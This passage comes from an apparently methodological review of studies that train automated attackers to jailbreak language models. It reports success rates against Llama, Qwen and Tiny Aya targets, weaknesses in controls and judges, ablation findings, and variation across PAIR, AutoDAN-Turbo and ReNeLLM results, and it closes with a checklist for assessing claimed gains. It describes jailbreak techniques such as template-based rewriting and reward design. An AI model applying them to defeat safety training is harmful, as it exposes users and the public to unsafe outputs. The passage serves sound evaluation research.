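| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The 59.2% success rate against Tiny Aya overstates the attacker's effect, because 38.8% of the requests succeeded in the control, which used no attack. In two of the eight comparisons, the attacker's interval overlaps the control's, so those gains are uncertain. The gain against Qwen3 4B, however, is large.

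However, the control doesn't show how much the learning contributed, because every attack began with a handmade jailbreak template, which the unmodified requests lacked. A comparison with an attacker that used the same templates and chose its rewrites at random would have isolated the effect of learning, but the researchers didn't report one. They didn't compare the system with a prompted attacker either.

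The researchers counted a reply as a success if it was similar enough to the reference answer and contained no refusal words. They avoided language-model judges because of the problems that Schwinn's group had found. The reference answers came from a model without safety training, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them may be refusals, which would inflate the success rates. The one success they print in detail is not very alarming. Asked how to teach children to access and use firearms, the target produced a long safety guide that recommended checking local laws, storing guns safely and finding a qualified instructor. The guide's similarity score was 0.93.

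The study's main purpose was to find out which parts of the method matter. The results are more mixed than the abstract suggests, which names graded rewards and long attack sequences as the main causes of success. Graded rewards worked better against the two Llama models, while the yes-or-no reward worked better against the other two. When the researchers added safety filters, graded rewards worked better in every combination, which fits the idea that they help most when success is rare. Longer sequences helped against the Llama models, hurt against Qwen and made little difference against Tiny Aya.

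Doubling the number of rewriting options from five to ten made the attacker worse, probably because it had more to learn from the same number of attempts. Adding a bonus for reaching a high score did not improve it. Training on 20 questions worked better than training on 5 or 520.

### How much results vary between studies

Two careful studies can report very different success rates for the same attack and target. Xu and colleagues and the Red-TTT study both tested PAIR against Llama 3 8B with objectives from HarmBench. PAIR succeeded on 37.0% of objectives in the first study and between 11.0% and 15.0% in the second. For AutoDAN-Turbo, the figures were 40.0% and 27.0%. The studies used different attacker models, judges and numbers of attempts, any of which could explain the gaps. Whether a trained attacker with a 35% success rate appears to outperform PAIR therefore depends on which study's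 figure it is compared with.

Repeating an attack can also change the result. Xu and colleagues had each method write ten prompts for each of twelve questions and measured how much the outcomes varied. Low variation doesn't show that an attack works, since one that always fails has none. For ReNeLLM, which had the highest average success rate of the 13 attacks they tested, the standard deviation averaged 0.44. The maximum for yes-or-no outcomes is about 0.5, and a method that succeeded about a quarter or three-quarters of the time would have a standard deviation of about 0.44. A second run could therefore succeed on quite different questions.

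Confidence intervals usually cover only some of this uncertainty. Mohammedalamen's group repeated the training, so their intervals include variation between training runs, but they used only 20 questions, and a different set might have given different rates. Most studies of trained attackers use a hundred or more objectives but only one training run, so their intervals leave out variation between runs. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier surveys, benchmarks and frameworks assessed attacks by success rate alone.

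### A checklist for a claimed gain over prompting

1. Did the judge that scored the test also supply the reward? If so, look for rescoring by people or by a program that checks actions.
2. When the judge changed, how many points of the lead remained?
3. Did a success require a useful answer or a specific action, or only the absence of a refusal?
4. How often did unmodified requests succeed, and how often did the judge accept replies known to be harmless?
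5. Was the baseline the same model before training, with the same instructions and number of attempts?
6. Did the researchers select tasks according to how either attacker had performed on them?
7. Did they repeat the training, and on how many objectives did they test the result?
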